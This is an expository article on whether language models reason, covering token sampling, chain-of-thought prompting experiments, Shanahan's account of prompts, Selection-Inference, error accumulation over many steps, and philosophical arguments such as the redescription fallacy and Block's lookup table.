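# Statistical and logical accounts of reasoning in language models, and what chain-of-thought prompting changes

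## Language models, sampling and the meanings of "inference"

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models, and people use them for problems in mathematics and logic, where the answer follows from the question with certainty and likelihood seems irrelevant. Researchers disagree about how to describe what happens when a model solves such a problem correctly. On a statistical account, training has fixed which words tend to follow which, and the output is a likely text. On a logical account, the model contains processes that follow the form of an argument, whatever its subject. Much of the dispute depends on how people use the words "sampling" and "inference". "Sampling" has a fairly exact meaning, but "inference" has three that are easy to confuse.

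### From a text to the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are one token each, but words in other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a 12-word German sentence that becomes 27 tokens. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at between 10,000 and 100,000.

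Given a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so every token gets a positive probability and the probabilities add up to one. For the text "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin show a model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

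These numbers are all that the model supplies. To get a word out of them, a program has to pick one, and the basic way is to draw at random. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the probabilities of the tokens. The dart lands on the piece for "all" 44 times in a hundred. When it does, the program adds "all" to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "the" now has a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. Say the dart lands on "the". Their example stops here, but suppose that on the third run the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.90. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the three:

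P("all the fish" | "So long and thanks for") = 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is a conditional probability, the probability of a token given everything before it, including the tokens that the program has just added. The same rule holds for a text of any length:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Drawing one token after another is exactly equivalent to drawing a whole text from the model's distribution over texts. If the program is run from the start a thousand times, about 305 of the runs will begin with "all the fish", which is the share that the product gives. The distribution also includes proofs and worked sums, which have probabilities like any other text.

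Developers usually adjust the probabilities before the draw, commonly with a temperature, a positive number T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With only the four candidates above, a temperature of 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. A temperature of 2 brings them closer together, at 0.35 and 0.15. As T rises further, all tokens approach equal probability. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the leading token approaches one, and in the limit the program picks the most probable token at each step. Engineers call this greedy decoding. It involves no chance, and its output can be quite unlike a typical random draw from the model. If the leading token has a probability of 0.45 at each of ten steps, a random draw reproduces the greedy text about once in 2,900 attempts.

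The probabilities come from training. Developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside its neural network, so that the model gives an enormous body of text as high a probability as possible. Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood estimation. A table of counts would fit the training text even better, but as Aboulalaâ points out, it would give any new text a probability of zero. The network avoids this because it represents similar contexts by similar lists of numbers, so what it learns from one context carries over to others that never occurred in training. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts is about how far it carries over.

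A model with only this training is a base model. Aboulalaâ stresses that its training objective contains no term for truth, so a high probability marks a text as typical rather than correct. This is true of base models but needs qualification for later stages of training, of which Jurafsky and Martin list three: developers train the model to follow instructions, then to match human preferences, and then, by reinforcement learning, to solve problems whose answers a program can check. In the third stage, correctness enters the objective because the model's parameters change according to whether its answers are right. This stage usually produces a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. A reasoning model still generates text one token at a time from a set of probabilities, but the further training has changed those probabilities.

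### Chain-of-thought prompting

The practice of writing out steps is older than reasoning models. Earlier researchers trained models to do it, either from scratch or by training an existing model further. Chain-of-thought prompting needs no such training and relies on the wording of the prompt, the text that a user supplies for the model to continue. Prompting also works by next-token prediction. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and a sign that an answer comes next, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin" once "Charles" is in place, because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

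*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, to the solved examples in a prompt. Researchers already knew that a model did better on a task if the prompt contained a few solved examples. In one such example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The standard prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt also includes the working: two cans of three balls make six, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. Given the standard prompt, the model answered 27. Given the prompt with the working, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

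With eight examples of this kind, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of the mathematical word problems in GSM8K, up from 17.9%. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces these figures. The gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models produced fluent steps that made no sense, and did worse than with the standard prompt.

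Wei and colleagues also tested which features of the prompt improved the model's answers. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than the standard prompt. So extra tokens without content were not enough, and the steps helped much only when they came before the answer.

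Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples. They placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, let the model continue, and fed the whole text back in with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". This raised the score of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Scores on commonsense questions showed no such gain.

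These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They measure how a change of wording affected the models of 2022, and developers now train models to write such steps without being asked. The decoding method still matters, though. Both teams used greedy decoding, so the experiments that started the discussion involved no random sampling. The objection that a chain of thought is "only sampling" can therefore hardly be about randomness. It must be about the distribution and what makes a text probable under it.

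### Valid arguments and three uses of "inference"

Logicians call an argument valid if it is impossible for its premises to be true and its conclusion false. Validity depends on an argument's form, not its subject, and does not require true premises. "Every whale is a fish; Moby is a whale; so Moby is a fish" is valid, although whales are mammals. "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is invalid, because a street-cleaning lorry could have wet the street, making both premises true and the conclusion false.

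Deductive inference is the step from premises to a conclusion that must be true if they are. A person or a system performs this step, whereas validity is a property of the argument itself. The argument about Moby would be just as valid if a parrot recited it. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, another Google model, to the right answer, and found 48 of them logically and mathematically correct. This is good evidence about the texts, but it does not settle what kind of process produced them.

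Statistical inference works out probabilities for something unknown, using data and a model of how the data arise. The wet street is a poor ground for a deduction and a perfectly good one for this. Suppose that it rains on 30% of nights, that rain always wets the street, and that on a dry night the street is wet one time in ten for other reasons. Then the probability of rain, given a wet street, is

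0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

The observation raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.81, but even correct arithmetic cannot make the conclusion certain. Bayesian statisticians call this kind of calculation "inference", as the blog post *Learning vs Inference* (2017) explains. Other statisticians use the word more broadly. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) defines it as going from sample data to a generalization.

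Engineers use "inference" in a plainer sense, to mean running a trained model. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines inference in a large language model as using a trained model to generate a response to a prompt, and notes that the word has a different meaning in statistics. Jurafsky and Martin likewise distinguish inference from training, as the two ways people work with a model. Engineers who discuss the cost of inference mean the cost of chips and electricity, and imply nothing about whether models reason.

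If inference means going from a sample to a generalization, as statisticians use the word, then a language model's inference happens mainly in training, when developers estimate its parameters from a body of text. Engineers use "inference" for running the model after training, when the parameters no longer change. Running the model is also statistical inference in a sense, because the model uses the text so far as data to assign probabilities to the unknown next token. Drawing a token comes after this calculation and adds no information about the text.

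Højer recommends that researchers describe language models as performing "inference" rather than "reasoning", because "inference" has fewer psychological associations. The advice has some merit, but it helps only if the reader knows which kind of inference is meant. Højer means statistical inference, treats it as much the same as prediction in machine learning, and denies that it guarantees logical consistency. A reader can therefore accept that models perform inference in Højer's sense without taking a position on whether they perform deduction.

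The meaning of the question "inference or sampling?" depends on how "inference" is used. For an engineer, there is no real choice to make, because sampling tokens is part of inference. A statistician would treat the two as stages of one procedure, in which the model computes the probabilities and the program then draws from them. The question is substantive only for deductive inference, where the issue is whether a system that produces probable tokens can, in doing so, also get from premises to what they guarantee. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan used "inference" in this deductive sense in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), when he denied that a prompt about Socrates and mortality instructs a model to carry out an inference. The paper gave the dispute much of its present form.

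## Shanahan's account of what a chain-of-thought prompt asks

Shanahan wrote the paper mainly to warn about vocabulary. By late 2022 chatbots were so fluent that people readily described them with words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks". Shanahan advised people to keep going back to how the underlying models work before using such words. The paper discusses reasoning in only a few pages, and its argument there builds on its earlier discussion of prediction and belief.

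### From likely words to the Socrates prompt

Shanahan describes a language model as a mathematical model of how tokens are distributed in the vast public body of human writing, and adds that further training on human feedback changes that distribution only slightly. People use such a model by sampling from it, so the only kind of question they can ask it is how a piece of text might continue. On Shanahan's account, a user who enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply. The model performs the same operation when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire", even though a reader sees the three results as a historical fact, a rhyme and a piece of fiction.

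Shanahan concludes from this that a bare model has no beliefs in the full sense. To have beliefs, a system must be able to update them in response to evidence from the world, and a model that only predicts text has no access to such evidence. It may give "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but this is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

This objection does not carry over to reasoning, which is why Shanahan calls the question of whether models reason "harder to settle". Whether an inference is valid does not depend on its content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can see that this follows without knowing what a squirgle is. So a model's lack of contact with the world does not disqualify it from reasoning.

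Shanahan bases his case for caution on what a prompt is. In his account, someone who types "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, rather than instructing the model to carry out a deductive inference. "Socrates is mortal" is both a likely continuation and the conclusion that follows from the premises. Because the argument is one of the most familiar in logic, that answer doesn't show whether the model made an inference or predicted a familiar phrase. An argument about made-up "squirgles" would be a better test, since its conclusion is not a stock phrase.

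Shanahan allows that the ability to complete such sentences might be enough if every reasoning problem took a single step. Most problems take several, so chain-of-thought prompting gives the model a longer text, S, made up of some worked examples and the user's new question. The user is still asking "what words are likely to follow the sequence S". Because the examples contain intermediate steps, the likely continuations contain them too, so the model generates them. Shanahan finds it remarkable that the resulting arguments are often valid and the answers often correct. But Shanahan writes that to the extent that a model appears to reason correctly, it does so by mimicking well-formed arguments in its training text or in the prompt.

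The claim about mimicry goes further than the rest of Shanahan's account. Developers train and run a base model in a way that makes a prompt a request for likely words, but this description of the task does not settle how the network finds them. Shanahan considers whether larger models could make so few mistakes that their performance matched that of a program built to do logic. He answers "Maybe", then asks how anyone would know, and how anyone could come to trust such a model.

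### What the prompt changes

It would be easy to take all this as the claim that chain-of-thought prompting turns an inference task into a sampling task. A revision of February 2023, which added a section on how models generalize, contains a sentence that invites this reading: with a suitable prompt, Shanahan writes, reasoning problems "are transformed into next token prediction problems". But on Shanahan's own account, the task was next-token prediction before anyone added the prompt. It would have been the same task if the user had typed the question alone. The prompt changes the text on which the probabilities depend. Without worked examples, the program samples from

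P(continuation | question)

and with them it samples from

P(continuation | worked examples, question).

For both of Wei and colleagues' prompts about the cafeteria, the model's task was to produce a likely continuation, and the worked steps in one prompt changed which continuation was likely. Chain-of-thought prompting changes the user's problem by making it part of a text whose likely continuation includes a solution.

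Shanahan illustrates the mechanism with nonsense words. Suppose that a prompt reads:

brink, brank -> brunk
spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy
crick, crack ->

The likely continuation is "cruck". People write many lists in which every item follows the same pattern, so after two complete items and part of a third, the most likely text is whatever completes the third. A chain-of-thought prompt is a longer list of this kind, in which each item has a problem, some steps and an answer. The examples set up a pattern that the model completes, so Shanahan thinks it misleading to say that they teach the model how to reason.

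Shanahan accepts that models sometimes solve problems absent from their training text, and says they could not do so by cutting and pasting fragments of it. He attributes this ability to the distribution, which is extremely complex and reflects what an enormous number of people have written. People usually follow a reasoning problem with an attempt to solve it, so an attempt is the likely continuation. Because public writing includes many problems with correct solutions, the most likely attempt is sometimes correct, even where a typical individual would get the problem wrong. Shanahan considers it plausible that a large model trained on suitable data acquires a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns.

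However, completing a pattern is not guaranteed to preserve truth. A prompt might contain two arguments with the same invalid form as inferring rain from a wet street, but about different subjects. The model would then probably continue with a third invalid argument, and the mechanism would be working just as it did for "cruck".

Some readers took the paper to say that language models are only next-token predictors. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, objected that this description leaves out much of what explains a model's behaviour. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, answered that he never meant the paper to be reductionist, and that he should have described tasks as "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it. He was asking whether people can apply a word such as "belief" to a model without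 caveats, and did not mean words like "really" and "just" to settle what models ultimately are. The journal version, published in February 2024, had already qualified the statement about likely words by referring to what a model really does "at the level of its underlying operation". With that qualification, the statement is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether a description at another level could include reasoning.

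In the same note, Shanahan says that, strictly speaking, only the function that computes the probabilities is the language model. The loop that samples one token after another belongs to a larger system that engineers build around the model, so the model and the loop produce a chain of thought together. The remedy Shanahan favoured replaces the loop and leaves the model unchanged.

### Theorem provers and Selection-Inference

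A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions by applying fixed rules. Given that all squirgles are splonky and that Gilfred is a squirgle, it matches the two statements to a rule and writes that Gilfred is splonky. If either premise is missing, the rule does not apply and the program does not write that conclusion. Shanahan calls the output of such a program faithful to logic, meaning that it comes from a process whose "causal structure mirrors the inferential structure of the problem". In other words, whatever justifies each line also causes the program to write it. A language model may print the same lines for a different reason. If it writes "Socrates is mortal" because the phrase is common, it might well do so even when the prompt omits the premise that all humans are mortal.

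Shanahan saw two ways to make a language model trustworthy in the same sense. Researchers could reverse-engineer the network and find a mechanism that works this way, which nobody had done at the time. Or they could embed the model in an algorithm that imposes the right causal structure from outside. He had already tried the second approach with colleagues at DeepMind. In *Large Language Models*, an online overview of this research, he recalls that chain-of-thought prompting often performed poorly and that the team devised an alternative.

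In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) began by testing DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 tasks related to logic. The models were fairly good at single steps but poor at chaining them together. Across 38 multiple-choice tasks, even the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance. Their method therefore has the model take one step at a time and splits each step in two.

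Every problem comes with a context, a list of statements that contains all the necessary facts and often some irrelevant ones. In one example the context includes the statements that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. The procedure is as follows:

1. **Selection.** The model receives the context and the question. The program uses the model's probabilities to score each statement in the context and takes the highest-scoring one, then repeats this until it has enough statements for one step. Here it picks the two about Emily and wolves.
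2. **Inference.** The model receives only the selected statements, without the question, and writes one new statement: Emily is afraid of mice.
3. **Repetition.** The program adds the new statement to the context and returns to selection. After a fixed number of rounds, it takes the last new statement as the answer.

The restrictions in the first two steps matter most. When the researchers let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts, so they limited it to scoring statements already in the context. Because the model does not see the question when it draws a conclusion, it cannot go straight from the question to a familiar answer. The algorithm controls only what each prediction can depend on, and the model's probabilities still determine what happens within each step.

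On ten tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 58.75% with Selection-Inference, 41.32% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 2.94% with neither. A model 40 times larger, with 280 billion parameters, scored 44.03% with a chain of thought and 31.19% without one, both lower than the small model's score with Selection-Inference. However, the 2.94% figure exaggerates the benefit of Selection-Inference, because these tests required the model to generate the expected answer word for word. When Creswell and colleagues let the same small model choose from a list of answers, which also makes lucky guesses easier, it scored 57.31% without writing any steps.

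The method does not make every step a deduction either. In another of the team's examples, the model selected the statements that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and inferred that lions are often white. In the next round it concluded that Greg, also a lion, is white. A reader can see which statements this conclusion rests on and that it does not follow from them.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, then defined what such a system should achieve. A reasoning trace, the record of its steps, is connected if every selected statement comes from the context or an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and each inference follows logically from its selection. The new system enforced connection by having the selection model name statements by label, such as "sent 3", and having the program fill in the text. The researchers added a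 model that judged after each step whether the latest inference answered the question. If no inference did so within a set number of steps, the system returned "Unknown". Another model scored unfinished traces so that the program could explore several and keep the best.

On ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic problems, this system answered 88.1% of questions correctly. A model of the same size that wrote a whole proof and then an answer got 65.4% right. Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether the answers depended on the context, by giving the models school science questions with the context from another question. The model that wrote whole proofs got 30% right, which suggests that it often answered without using the context. Their own system, without the search over traces, got 9.4% right.

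This is good evidence that the answers depended on the selected statements, which is one of two requirements for faithfulness to logic. The other is that each inference be correct, which Creswell and Shanahan say they cannot guarantee because a language model still writes it. The scores also fell steeply as the problems got longer, from 99.4% for one step to 63.4% for five. These scores come from the small models of 2022 and are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the difficulty with long arguments is more general.

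### How errors accumulate over many steps

Shanahan gives no figure for how reliable each step would have to be before anyone could trust a long argument. A simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose that each step is wrong with probability ε, that errors are independent of each other, and that the final answer is correct only if every step is. Then the probability of a correct answer after N steps is

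P(correct) = (1 − ε)^N

as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out, with the same conditions. If each step is 99% reliable, an argument of 100 steps comes out right with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the task length at which the chance of success drops to one half. That length is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε), which is 69 steps at 99% per-step reliability and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible argument about ten times as long.

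Critics of language models, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, have used the formula to argue against next-token prediction in general. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a version in which each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, so a 200-token text has a more than 86% chance of containing an error. This version counts any departure from a single correct text as an error. That is too strict for most arguments, since people can word the same valid step in many ways, so it makes more sense to count steps than tokens.

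In the formula, ε is zero for a theorem prover, apart from bugs, so the length of an argument does not affect its reliability. A proof checker gives the same assurance about a finished formal proof, whatever process wrote it. For a language model working alone, ε is above zero, and the formula's other assumptions are doubtful too.

One assumption is that the error rate stays the same at every step. If it did, the 99.4% accuracy that Creswell and Shanahan measured on one-step problems would imply about 97% on five-step problems, but they measured 63.4%. A likely reason is that choosing the first statements for a long proof requires planning, as Creswell and colleagues had noted, so the steps of a long problem are harder to begin with. Guo, Wu and Yiu report a similar pattern in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), on puzzles that require a model to track a changing arrangement. GPT-4o, an OpenAI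 model from 2024, solved 78% of puzzles that needed at least 10 moves. A constant error rate would give 47% at 30 moves, but the model solved 34%.

Errors are also not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task needs no planning, and most models got the first step right almost every time. But the more wrong totals the researchers inserted into the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at a given later turn. A model trained to continue text consistently with what came before apparently also continues a run of mistakes. Reasoning models did not show this effect. The best of them, a version of GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, while DeepSeek-V3, without a chain of thought, could not complete four.

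When a model checks and revises its work, a different assumption fails, that a single wrong step ruins the answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from a physics problem about the decay of a moving particle. In its first attempt, the model set up an inequality the wrong way round at step 6 and reached a wrong answer. It checked its work and rejected the answer, but identified step 10 as the error, so it went back to step 9, tried again and failed again. In a second check, it identified step 6 as the error. It then restarted from step 5 and solved the problem, although by the formula the mistake at step 6 should have ruined the answer.

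Even an imperfect check can make a model much more likely to get through a long series of steps without an error. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its check catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and it redoes each rejected step until one passes. About one accepted step in a thousand is then wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to about 90%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. A check can also flag a step that comes after the real mistake, as the first check did in the physics problem. The mistake then stays in the text and can mislead the next attempt.

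Checking of this kind makes correct answers more likely but does not make the process faithful to logic in Shanahan's sense, because the check may miss a mistake. When an ordinary program can carry out a step exactly, developers can remove this uncertainty by letting the model call the program. On the puzzles that Guo and colleagues used, models that could call programs reached 76–94% accuracy, compared with 17–42% for models that used only a chain of thought.

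## Whether predicting text rules out reasoning

It is roughly true that a base model only predicts the next token. People often conclude from this that language models do not reason, but the conclusion follows only if predicting text excludes reasoning, which anyone making the argument has to show. Whether it does depends on what "predicts the next token" describes.

### The task and the procedure

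David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, held that a full account of an information-processing system describes it at three levels. The first is the task, which is what the system computes and why. The second is the procedure, which covers the steps from input to output and how the system represents information along the way. The third is the physical realisation, the neurons or circuits that carry out the steps. In Marr's example of a cash register, the task is addition, and the register could add in decimal or binary, using metal wheels or electronics.

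A thought experiment from 2009 shows that the same task can be done in different ways. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, alone in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and get back the correct sums. In one version, the book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on, until they reach the printed sum. In the other version, the book is a pamphlet with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying.

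Both books give the right answer for every list. Levesque says that the person with the pamphlet is adding, while the person with the enormous book is only looking up answers. Someone outside who knew only the task could not tell which book was in the room.

"Predict the next token" describes a task that a network could do in different ways. If a text reads "4,817 + 2,965 =", a network that gives "7,782" a high probability may have stored this sum, estimated it from similar sums, or added the digits column by column. All three are ways of predicting the text, and the last is also addition. Similarly, when a text gives the premises of an argument, one way to predict the next line is to work out what follows from them.

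### The redescription fallacy

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring how a model works from the task it was trained on. The fallacious argument is that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot have a sophisticated ability such as reasoning. Millière and Buckner object that this argument ignores later training, which optimises the model for things besides prediction, and that it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

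The more serious mistake is to confuse the training objective with the procedure the network learns. A critic can avoid the point about later training by discussing only base models, but even for those, the objective does not determine how the network meets it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber draw an analogy with natural selection, which favours whatever helps organisms leave offspring and has produced eyes. Saying that an eye just helps its owner reproduce does not explain how the eye works or show that its owner cannot see.

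The fallacy is still easy to find. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, discuss abduction, or reasoning from an observation to an explanation. They call a model's internal processes "entirely stochastic", meaning that chance governs them, and say that only correlations in data drive the output. In their view, asking a model to think step by step makes it mimic how people lay out their steps, without deducing anything. That style, they say, tends to go with correct solutions in the training text.

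Randomness gives this argument little support. Floridi and colleagues count even greedy decoding as stochastic in effect, partly because training starts from random parameters. They also accept that a Bayesian network, a program that calculates with probabilities, can in effect perform abduction when it finds the most probable explanation for a patient's symptoms. So a probabilistic process can still draw inferences. The language model is supposed to differ because it has no explicit logical rules and does not test its hypotheses. These claims about its procedure may be correct, but the fact that its tokens are sampled is no evidence for them.

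Language models might still be unable to reason, even if the fact that they predict text doesn't prove it. Millière and Buckner take seriously the sceptical view that models interpolate, doing well on problems close to their training examples and failing on problems further away. They also accept that a model's training data and objective plausibly limit what it can learn, and that mathematicians can prove that networks of a certain design cannot solve certain problems without extra steps or changes to the design. Each of these arguments adds a checkable premise about how the network generalises or how it was built, rather than relying only on the fact that it predicts text.

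### Language models as Markov kernels

Højer has a more formal argument that language models do not reason. It starts from the idea of a Markov process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and not on how the process got there. Snakes and ladders is an example, since a player's chances on the next throw depend on the square and not on earlier throws. A Markov kernel is the rule that assigns to each present state the probabilities of what comes next. The argument has four steps:

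1. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, the largest number of tokens it can take as input. The text in the window fixes the probabilities of the next token, so the model is a Markov kernel, a fixed map from contexts to token probabilities.
2. Training adjusts this map to fit the patterns in a body of text.
3. Nothing in that objective requires the map to respect logical implication.
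4. When a model's output looks logical, it therefore reflects a regularity that the map has picked up from the data, and not a logical mechanism.

The first step is correct. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves it for any model that generates one token at a time from a limited window. The paper illustrates the result with a tiny model with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. The model was trained on a string of 40 digits, in which each new digit was 0 if the previous three had an even sum and 1 otherwise. Only 14 contexts fit in the window, so the whole kernel can be written on a page.

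That page would not show which procedure produced it. For the eight contexts that fill the window, a program could add the three digits and check whether the sum is even, or it could store eight answers, and the kernel would be the same. Zekri and colleagues leave the model's internal structure unspecified because their proof does not depend on it. The proof therefore cannot help Højer show that a model contains no logical mechanism.

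Højer asks whether the network's complexity matters, and answers that it is still a model optimised to give the most likely next token. This answer again relies on the training objective. Højer also mentions a more promising precedent. Researchers proved that some simple networks, which turn words into lists of numbers, approximate a known mathematical operation on a table of how strongly words are associated in a text. This result describes what the networks compute after training. A comparable proof that a large language model computes nothing beyond word associations would support Højer's conclusion, but the Markov result is not such a proof.

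### A theorem prover that picks its steps at random

A Markov kernel can contain a logical mechanism. One example is a theorem prover with a random element. Suppose the prover has a notepad with room for a fixed number of lines, which holds three premises: Gilfred is a squirgle, all squirgles are splonky, and everything splonky is round. At each step, the prover uses its rules of inference to list every new line that follows from what is on the notepad, then picks one at random, with equal chances, and writes it down.

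| Lines added so far | Possible next lines, with their probabilities |
|---|---|
| None | "Gilfred is splonky" (1/2), "All squirgles are round" (1/2) |
| "Gilfred is splonky" | "All squirgles are round" (1/2), "Gilfred is round" (1/2) |
| "All squirgles are round" | "Gilfred is splonky" (1/2), "Gilfred is round" (1/2) |

After two steps, the probability that the program has written "Gilfred is round" is one half. After three, it is certain to have written it, because only three new lines follow from the premises. When the notepad is full, the program erases its oldest line. This can stop it from finishing a long proof, but every remaining line still follows from the original premises.

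The program is a Markov kernel, since the notepad fixes the probabilities of the next line. Its logical behaviour is also a regularity in the kernel, in that every line that does not follow logically has a probability of zero. But this regularity exists because the program applies a rule of inference first and then chooses at random among the valid lines. In Shanahan's terms, the program is faithful to logic.

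Højer's best reply is the third step of the argument, that a programmer built validity into the prover, whereas nobody built it into a language model. The difference is real, because the softmax function gives every token a positive probability. A program that samples from the model's full distribution therefore always has some chance of writing an invalid step, while the prover has none. Højer cites experiments in which models were logically inconsistent, and proposes measures of how far a model's probabilities depart from what logic requires.

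However, a network could learn to generalise by a logical rule even though its training objective does not require it. Zekri and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, while the map from contexts to next tokens has around 10^9632 entries. Even if each training token determined one entry, training would determine only about one entry in 10^9620. The rest depend on how the network generalises. If a logical rule improves predictions on text that contains many valid arguments, training will tend to favour it. Whether training has produced such a rule depends on the particular network.

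The reply is also weaker for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning adds correctness to their training objective. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) points out that the program that checks a model's answers can also check its intermediate steps. The objective rewards validity if the program checks every line of a formal proof, but if it checks only the answer, a model can earn the reward with a bad argument that happens to reach the correct answer. Either way, the reward makes some outputs more likely but cannot reduce the probability of an invalid step to exactly zero.

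Højer is therefore right that training does not guarantee validity. But such a guarantee would be an odd requirement for reasoning, because people don't meet it. Millière and Buckner cite psychological experiments in which people accepted invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion was believable.

### Block's lookup table

Kempt and Lavie reach the opposite conclusion to Højer's. They think that the comparison with parrots no longer fits reasoning models, and that a simulation of human reasoning can itself be a form of reasoning, "learned and performed as a behavior". They argue this partly from the process, in which they say a model uses its own text as material for further steps. But as far as their case rests on behaviour, it faces a problem that philosophers already knew from the debate about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine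 and tries to tell which is which.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass such a test without thinking. Programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. All its answers are sensible, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers, who thought of every reply in advance.

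Block makes the same point with a chess player, Jones, who faces two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. The moves are brilliant, but we can't judge Jones's ability from them.

A similar machine could store word problems with fully worked, correct solutions, and print these chains of thought without carrying out any of the steps. So sound chains of thought, like those Wei and colleagues found, do not by themselves show that a model reasoned. Block does not conclude that a reasoner has to work as people do. A machine that draws inferences from English sentences could apply its rules to the English directly, or first translate the sentences into an artificial language that displays their logical form. Block treats these as two engineering options, and does not think this difference would make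 a being unintelligent. The table fails because it does not draw inferences in either way.

An obvious objection is that no one could build the table. Its size can be roughly estimated for word problems. Block quotes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Three such sentences would then give 10⁴⁵ texts. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that English carries about five bits of information per word. A text of 30 words, roughly the length of the problem about Roger's tennis balls, would then carry 150 bits, which also gives about 10⁴⁵ possible texts (2¹⁵⁰). The two figures agree partly by luck, because Block's three sentences total 60 words and would give about 10⁹⁰ texts at Shieber's rate.

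Most of these texts are not mathematical problems, so a table of mathematical problems alone would need fewer than 10⁴⁵ entries. A deliberately low estimate counts only the versions of one story, in which someone has some objects, buys more and gives some away. With a thousand names, a thousand kinds of object and three numbers up to a thousand, the story has 10¹⁵ versions. If ten trillion words of training text consisted entirely of 30-word problems, they would contain about 3 × 10¹¹ problems, which could cover at most one in 3,000 of those versions.

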